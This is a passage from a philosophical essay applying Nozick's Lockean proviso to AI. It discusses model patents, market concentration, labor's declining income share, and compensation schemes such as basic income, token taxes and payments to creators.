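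Nozick's patent argument is more restrictive. It would let anyone who independently builds a similar model use and sell it, and would end a patent at about the time others would have made the invention anyway. In AI that time may be short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks. Eight days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. If rivals need only months to match a model, Nozick's rule would allow only months of patent protection instead of the usual 20 years.

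That estimate is rough because Nozick wanted to know how long discovery would take without knowledge of the original, and AI developers watch one another closely. Similar benchmark scores also don't make two models the same invention. When Epoch AI graded the two models by hand on tasks from its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below its rival.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) observe in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI labs seek to train on one another's outputs. A competitor that does this has not made an independent discovery. A firm may forbid the practice in its contracts with customers, but it will have a harder time claiming a natural right against everyone else if it defends its own training by arguing that copying published text takes nothing away.

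### Markets

Li, following Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, describes the AI industry as an oligopoly of leading technology firms. Nozick's proviso does not forbid such an oligopoly. A translation agency that loses its clients to a chatbot is like the seller in Nozick's example who loses his customers to a competitor. The proviso would apply only if a firm gained control of the whole supply of something that others had been free to use.

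Nozick thought rising prices would usually prevent that. Vincent and colleagues give reasons to think they won't in the case of information. Anyone can copy information for almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero. Large firms can profit from it in ways small ones cannot, and firms that combine have more power than the total they had separately. Vincent and colleagues see no natural limit to this process and call its extreme form a "capital singularity," in which very few actors hold most financial, informational and market power.

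If they are right, Nozick's main economic reason for expecting no total monopolies is weak for information. But information is easy to gather because copying it leaves the original in place, and for the same reason gathering it is harmless under the proviso. A firm could copy every public text in the world and would breach the proviso only if it also shut others out, perhaps by buying exclusive licenses from every important archive.

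So far, no firm controls the supply of capable AI. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail the leading closed ones by some months. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Amazon's downloadable model Ergo passed 65% of tasks on the company's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

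Prices have also fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. These figures track the price of a fixed level of ability, so they are weak evidence of what the best model costs. Even a monopolist may also cut prices when its costs fall. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that buyers are paying more for what they could already do with AI a year ago.

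### Chips, power and sites

A firm that holds a chip does exclude everyone else from using it. But firms buy their chips from manufacturers, and Nozick says that someone who bought the researcher's entire stock of the drug would not breach the proviso. By the same reasoning, a firm could buy every advanced chip made in a year, so long as others could still get the materials to make more. Many people will find this hard to accept, especially if a hospital or a university needed some of those chips. This conclusion follows from Nozick's view that the proviso protects access to what people would have had without the maker.

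Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, worries that a few firms may hoard training data and computing power, and suggests that a different limit in Locke, the ban on letting things spoil, might apply. He admits that firms will probably use the computing power they hold, which is a serious problem for the suggestion, because chips in constant use are not going to waste. He needs the condition that "enough, and as good" be left for others, but he quotes it in a passage arguing that users who adapt AI tools to their own purposes mix their labor with them and so gain a property claim to them. Nozick's puzzle about the tomato juice applies to that argument, because it is unclear whether such a user would own the tool or only the changes.

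Natural resources are closer to Nozick's example of the only water hole. Suppose a data center pumps so much from an aquifer that neighboring farmers can no longer draw on it freely, as they used to. They have lost the use of a resource that nobody built. They have a complaint under the single-appropriation baseline. Under the no-property baseline, they have one only if this loss outweighs everything they gain from living in a society with private property, which is unlikely unless they have no other water. The same reasoning would apply to a bottling plant that pumped as much.

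### Labor's share of income

The labor share is the fraction of the value of output that goes to workers as pay. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports an official U.S. estimate of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows that in the third quarter the share was 1.6% lower than a year before, a drop of a little under one percentage point.

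It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. An economist at the bank ING told S&P Global (2026) that AI had raised productivity and let many firms delay or reduce hiring, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) blamed automation more generally. Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, attributes most of the productivity gains to a decade of earlier automation, less hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. The timing also casts some doubt on AI's role. Jayakumar's *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (2026) quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis's finding that in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, workers' share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression. None of these accounts compares firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, so they cannot isolate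 its effect.

Pay can also rise while labor's share falls. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that output per hour rose 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the labor share fell 1.4% in the official series. Together, these figures imply that hourly pay rose about 1.5% (1.029 × 0.986 ≈ 1.015), adjusted for the prices of what businesses produce. Consumer prices can rise faster than those prices, and Shopifreaks reports that inflation left real pay flat or slightly down in the following quarter.

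For Nozick, what matters is how workers become worse off. A translator whose clients switch to a chatbot still has her languages and her computer. She has lost buyers, and the proviso does not count that loss. A fisherman would have a different complaint if a firm enclosed his lake to cool its servers, because he would have lost the means of his work. The ING economist's explanation, that firms need fewer new workers, describes a loss like the translator's.

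In an extreme case, however, someone could fall below the no-property baseline. Nozick thinks private property makes up for the loss of open land partly because it gives people a choice of employers. If AI became so cheap and capable that nobody would pay for a certain person's labor, and she owned nothing, she might be worse off than if she could farm or forage on unowned land. She would then have a claim under the proviso, but mainly against the people who own the land and other natural resources she could have lived on. AI would be like the drought in Nozick's water-hole case, which limits an owner's rights through no fault of his. The American economy as a whole is far from this point, since more than half of output still goes to workers, though some individuals may be much closer.

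Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, addresses the beneficiaries of AI more directly, and is unusual in applying Nozick's theory to AI by name. Nye argues that automation has harmed workers mainly by pushing them into worse jobs, and cites figures showing that average real wages in the United States peaked at $23.68 an hour in 1973 and were $22.65 in 2018. He then imagines five people swimming from a shipwreck toward an island. Bill gets there first, fences it off and lets the others ashore only if they agree to terrible terms, such as becoming his slaves.

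Nye derives the Sufficiency Proviso from this. It applies to people whose resources trace back to an acquisition that left others without what they need to escape destitution. These people must give others the opportunity to escape it if they can do so fairly easily. Nye concludes that high earners who gained most from AI owe help to workers at risk of destitution.

Nozick would agree with Nye about Bill, but he need not accept Nye's principle. The swimmers could have used the island if Bill had left it alone, whereas displaced workers were never free to use an AI company's machines. Nye's principle doesn't require that people could otherwise have used what was taken, and it replaces the baseline with a fixed minimum. It may be the better principle, but Nye is wrong to suggest that libertarians are already committed to it. Nye also argues that the state owes workers restitution because it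 taxed them to fund AI research, but that argument relies on rectification instead.

Mack's proviso gives workers somewhat more to appeal to, because it protects their chances to use their abilities. The labor share would be poor evidence that the proviso had been violated, since it describes the whole economy and Mack is concerned with what is open to a particular person. An illustrator would have to show that the market had left her far less work than its supporters would expect. If many competing firms sell cheap images, the firms can reply that a working market is expected to lower prices and displace some illustrators. Her case would be much stronger if a few firms controlled tools that every illustrator needed and refused to supply them to her. Downloadable models make such exclusion difficult for now.

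## What the compensation clause would require

Cohen points out in a footnote that without the compensation clause, Nozick's weaker condition would forbid the kind of capitalist society Nozick defends, in which all common land has become private property and some people own none. Cohen adds that the clause would stop the regress from Z to A even under the stringent proviso, because Y could take the last plot and compensate Z for the lost chance to appropriate.

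### Compensation without a payment

The compensation need not be money. In one of Cohen's examples, someone encloses a beach that everyone has used for free and charges a dollar a day. But he picks up the litter every night, or dyes the sand attractive colors, and everyone who wants to use the beach would rather pay a dollar for it now than have the old beach for nothing. He has satisfied Nozick's proviso, even though he pays the beach's users nothing.

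The example works only because every visitor prefers the new beach. Suppose the improvements are worth three dollars a day to most visitors but only fifty cents to one. The owner could charge the others almost three dollars and keep nearly all the benefit. But even a one-dollar charge would leave that one visitor fifty cents worse off, so the owner would have to give her a discount.

A defender of AI firms could argue that cheap or free chatbots compensate people in the same way. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the benefit in *What is Generative AI Worth?* by measuring how much money American adults would accept to go without AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. With 115 million adult users, the March figure comes to about $172 billion a year. The median was much lower, rising from $3.40 to $11.40. The Stanford Digital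 Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same estimates, reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026.

Nozick's test applies to each person separately, so the $172 billion total is the wrong figure to use. Half the respondents would give up chatbots for $11.40 a month or less, about $137 a year. That might compensate someone for losing a minor free website, but not for losing their livelihood. Some people may also have asked for more because their colleagues would keep using chatbots while they went without. If so, the survey overstates how much worse off they would be if nobody had chatbots.

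Most users have not lost the free use of anything to an AI firm, so the firm owes them no compensation. If a firm has taken such use away, it must keep compensating the people who lost it. For example, if a firm closed a public archive and offered a free chatbot in return, the historical shadow of the proviso would limit its freedom to start charging for the chatbot later.

### One worker and four answers

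The French socialist Charles Fourier held that people were owed a guaranteed minimum because civilization had taken away their freedom to gather food, graze animals and hunt. In a note in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick replies that compensation is owed only to people, if there are any, who have lost more from civilization than they have gained.

How much they have lost depends on the baseline. In an invented example, a freelance picture researcher's yearly position falls from $60,000 to $35,000. Competition with AI accounts for $20,000 of the loss. The other $5,000 comes from an AI firm gaining control of a free archive of old photographs and closing it to the public. The table includes an equal-share baseline, which is how she would fare if everyone had an equal share of resources. Nozick would reject that baseline, but it shows how much the answers can differ.

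| Baseline | Her position at the baseline | Compensation due |
|---|---|---|
| No property | 5 | 0 |
| Single appropriation, excluding losses from competition | 40 | 5 |
| Single appropriation, including losses from competition | 60 | 25 |
| Equal share | 80 | 45 |

Her position on the second line is 40 because competition would have cost her 20 even if the archive had stayed open. Nozick's exclusion of competition therefore matters more to her than his choice between the first two baselines. The equal-share figure is the largest, but AI did not cause all of it, because she was already 20 below that baseline when she had 60.

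The lines also differ in who would have to pay. The firm that closed the archive owes the $5,000. If it gave her a chatbot that she valued at the survey's median, it would owe about $4,900. If she valued it at the survey's average, about $1,500 a year, it would owe $3,500. Many competing firms caused the $20,000 loss, and Nozick has no rule for dividing the compensation among them because he thinks they owe nothing. Everyone who has more than an equal share would have to pay the equal-share claim, including people who have nothing to do with AI.

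### Jobs or income for people without work

Nozick arrives at zero compensation by weighing all the benefits of private property against the researcher's loss. In *Libertarianism Left and Right, the Lockean Proviso, and the Reformed Welfare State*, Daskal (2010) objects that this counts too many benefits. He calls an appropriation "excessive" if it fails to leave enough and as good for others, and argues that only the benefits of excessive appropriation can offset its harms.

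In Daskal's example, a wealthy man named Jon moves in next to Lisa and improves his house, which raises the value of hers. He then starts more building work that covers her property in dust. Jon refuses to pay for the cleaning because she is still better off than before he arrived. Daskal thinks Jon still owes her compensation, measured against how she would be without the dusty work. Similarly, even if a surgeon may amputate a man's leg to save his life, having saved his life last year does not entitle the surgeon to amputate the leg now. This is a convincing reply to Nozick, and it supports the same conclusion as Spafford's example of the nurse. The firm that closed the archive could count any benefits that came from closing it, but not everything the researcher gains from living in a market economy.

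Daskal thinks the serious harm of excessive appropriation is that people lose the chance to use their labor productively. If someone fences one field, others can work elsewhere, but once every field has an owner, people can work only where an owner lets them, which in a modern economy means finding a job. He doesn't think the harm is losing the chance to appropriate, since few people in rich countries appropriate anything and most live well without it.

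Because no single owner caused this situation, Daskal applies the historical shadow to the property system as a whole and concludes that everyone who benefits from it owes a share of the compensation. He suggests taxing people in proportion to how much they benefit.

People who cannot find work should then get either an income or a job. Daskal prefers publicly funded jobs, because in the United States a cash payment would also have to make up for the stigma of living on welfare. Anyone able to work who refused such a job would get nothing. He cites a Georgia program for hard-to-employ welfare recipients. Its least effective site eventually placed 35% of them in unsubsidized jobs, and better-run sites placed up to 70%. He does not say how many would have found work without the program.

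This argument gives workers displaced by AI a better claim than Nozick's own version does, because the reason nobody will hire them doesn't matter. Their complaint is that everything they might have worked with already belongs to someone, so Nozick's exclusion of competition doesn't rule it out. But the argument requires a loose reading of Nozick, who writes about people losing the free use of things, not the use of their labor. Daskal says he is more concerned with the best version of the proviso than with what Nozick meant. Daskal's version also covers only people without work, so the picture researcher, who still earns a living, would probably get nothing for the part of her loss that came from competition.

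Public jobs would be a poor remedy if AI could do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people. A job that produces nothing anyone wants hardly restores the chance to work productively, so income would be better compensation. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, cite a related economic result. If labor loses most of its value, tying payments to work is worthwhile only when work has benefits that people fail to take into account, such as social ties or daily structure.

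Daskal admits he cannot say how large the payments should be. The amount depends on how well people would have lived if everyone had left enough and as good for others. If one imagines barren land, they would barely have survived and the payments can be low, but if the land is fertile, the payments must be much higher. He sees no principled way to choose between the two, so he has corrected which benefits count but left the baseline undetermined.

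### A basic income for everyone

Matt Zwolinski, a libertarian philosopher, made a broader case in 2015. *The Libertarian Case for a Basic Income Guarantee* (Rodgers and Rodgers 2016) sets it out before criticizing it. Zwolinski imagines Peter, who owns nothing but his labor and must find an employer and obey even arbitrary orders, or go hungry. Zwolinski says property is coercive because owners threaten force against anyone who violates their rights. He argues that it can be just only if it does not leave people like Peter worse off in the way the proviso forbids, so a society with private property must help anyone whom general prosperity has left behind. He denies that taxing people to pay for this help violates their property rights, because those rights would not be legitimate without it.

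So far, this supports payments only to people the system has harmed, as in Nozick's reply to Fourier. Zwolinski extends them to everyone for practical reasons. Judging each claim would be expensive, require officials to pry into people's lives, and give those officials a dangerous amount of power.

Rodgers and Rodgers object that Zwolinski has shown only that private property might breach the proviso. To justify a basic income, he would have to show that breaches are common and that it is hard to tell who caused them and who suffered from them. In Mack's example, Adam clearly owes Zelda something for keeping things out of her reach. But a third person, Yolanda, cannot demand a basic income from everyone just because the same might happen to her.

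They also ask why the rich should pay, since a person can get rich without violating anyone's rights. A tax on the rich alone would require the government to look into everyone's finances, although Zwolinski wanted to protect privacy. They follow Nozick in regarding taxes on earnings as a kind of forced labor.

Their best objection is the demand for evidence of actual breaches. The objection about forced labor is much weaker, because on Nozick's own account an owner's title never included the power to push people below their baseline, so making him pay what he owes them violates no right of his. But this reply applies only to people who owe something, so it would let a court collect 5 from the firm that closed the archive but would not let the government tax a surgeon to pay for a basic income.

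AI could strengthen Zwolinski's case. If it left millions of people without work, no court could trace each person's loss to a particular owner. If Daskal is right that this would breach the proviso, a general payment funded by taxes might be the only workable form of compensation. Until AI causes unemployment on that scale, Rodgers and Rodgers have the stronger argument.

### Who would pay and who would receive

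Proposals for sharing the gains from AI seldom mention the proviso. One of them, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), appeared three years before ChatGPT. It proposed that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The share would depend on how a firm's profits compared with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A firm would give nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If it made $5 trillion when world product was $268 trillion, it would give about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. The money would go to humanity broadly, with special attention to harms from AI.

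Nozick could not object to a promise that firms made voluntarily, and he would enforce it as a contract. But the proviso does not require it, because large profits do not show that a firm has taken anything from anyone. The firm that closed the archive owes the picture researcher 5 even if it loses money, while a firm that made trillions from a model trained on old books might owe nothing. The Windfall Clause suits the proviso better than national taxes in one respect, because people who lose the use of something have a claim wherever they live, and O'Keefe and colleagues stress that their clause could send money across borders.

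Token taxes would be compulsory. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model processes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies pay a percentage of that charge in tax. The country where people used the model would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too. Companies might pass the cost on to their customers, and Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to work out how much of it they would pass on.

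The tax would apply only to final consumers, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage investment. A student who pays for a chatbot would therefore bear some of the tax, while an advertising agency that replaced its illustrators with a model would not. This may be sensible economics, but if the tax were meant to compensate the illustrators, it would charge the wrong people. It would also treat a firm that closed a public archive the same as one that took nothing. Irwin and colleagues defend the tax as a remedy for falling government revenue, lower living standards and inequality, and do not claim that AI firms have taken anything from the commons.

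A tax on economic rents would fit the proviso better, because the owners of things that earn rent often exclude people from something they cannot replace. Korinek and Lockwood define rent as profit beyond what was needed to persuade someone to invest. Their examples of things that can earn it are unimproved land, rights to radio spectrum and unique datasets. They favor taxing rents for a different reason, which is that doing so discourages no useful activity. Some rents would therefore be taxed even though the proviso would not require compensation for them. A firm might earn rent from a unique dataset that it created itself, for example, and Nozick would compare that firm to the researcher who made the drug. The comparison would not apply to a firm that earned rent from a public archive that had been closed to others.

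Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways governments could distribute money if AI took over most work, leaving aside how they would raise it. A basic income gives people cash, and basic services give them things like food and housing. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies and pays out the dividends. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves and may be able to vote as shareholders. Trammell and Ho rank most of these options by how much control they give people over capital. In the most extreme version, each citizen owns some equipment and can shut it down remotely, much as workers can stop work by going on strike.

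All of these would go to everyone, so Nozick's reply to Fourier applies to them. The ranking still matters for anyone with a claim. Appropriation excludes people permanently, so their compensation has to last as well. A government can cancel a cash payment more easily than it can take away shares, which is some reason to compensate people with capital. This reason is not decisive, because rich countries already support many people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly, as Trammell and Ho point out. The shutdown switch goes well beyond compensation, because it would give citizens something like a joint owner's veto, which Nozick's theory denies them.

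### Paying creators

If writers and artists are to be paid for training data, it is clearer who should pay whom. But the proviso usually doesn't require these payments, because training on a work leaves it available to everyone else.

Creators can also lose customers because of such payments. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' work alongside images from an AI system trained on it. One of its two creators produces better work than the other. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it must keep the price of creators' work low enough for the weaker creator to make sales, because otherwise she would leave and withdraw her data. If it must share its AI revenue, she will stay for that income alone. The platform then raises the price of creators' work,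 and she loses all her customers to the AI system, even though its images are no better or cheaper than without the payments.

Both creators end up with more money than they would have without the payments, while consumers are worse off. By Nozick's standard, the weaker creator has no complaint, since her new income more than makes up for her lost sales. If independence counts too, as Cohen thinks it should, it is less clear whether she has a complaint, because she no longer sells photographs and lives on a share of someone else's revenue.

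The result comes from a theoretical model and depends on the platform needing data that creators can take away. A firm that has already copied their work from public websites has no such reason to protect their sales, so withholding payment from creators would not help them keep their customers. The method of payment also matters. When Luo and colleagues paid two creators according to how much each one's work improved the AI system, the creator who contributed less sometimes earned too little to stay.

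### Who owns the saved wages?

The philosopher John K. Davis (2025) defends payments to displaced workers without using the proviso. In *Automation Creates a New Kind of Collective Property*, he argues that when machines replace workers and not enough new jobs appear, the money employers save belongs to everyone collectively. A government could then use it to pay basic incomes to the unemployed without violating anyone's property rights. He thinks the fund would be large enough however many people lost their jobs, because it would equal the wages lost. He distinguishes this money from other kinds of collective property, such as the natural world. His argument would not require anyone to show that an AI firm had taken something from the commons, or to choose a baseline.

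Nozick would reply that the money belonged to the employer before payday, and that a worker who loses her job has no claim to next year's wages. Even if Davis is right about who owns the savings, they may be hard to collect. When one translation agency replaces its translators with AI, it keeps the savings at first. Once its rivals do the same, competition lowers prices and much of the money goes to customers. The government could not take the full amount from the agencies, because they would no longer have it. To collect the rest, it would have to tax customers for buying cheaper translations, and Davis would need to explain why the customers' savings belong to everyone too.
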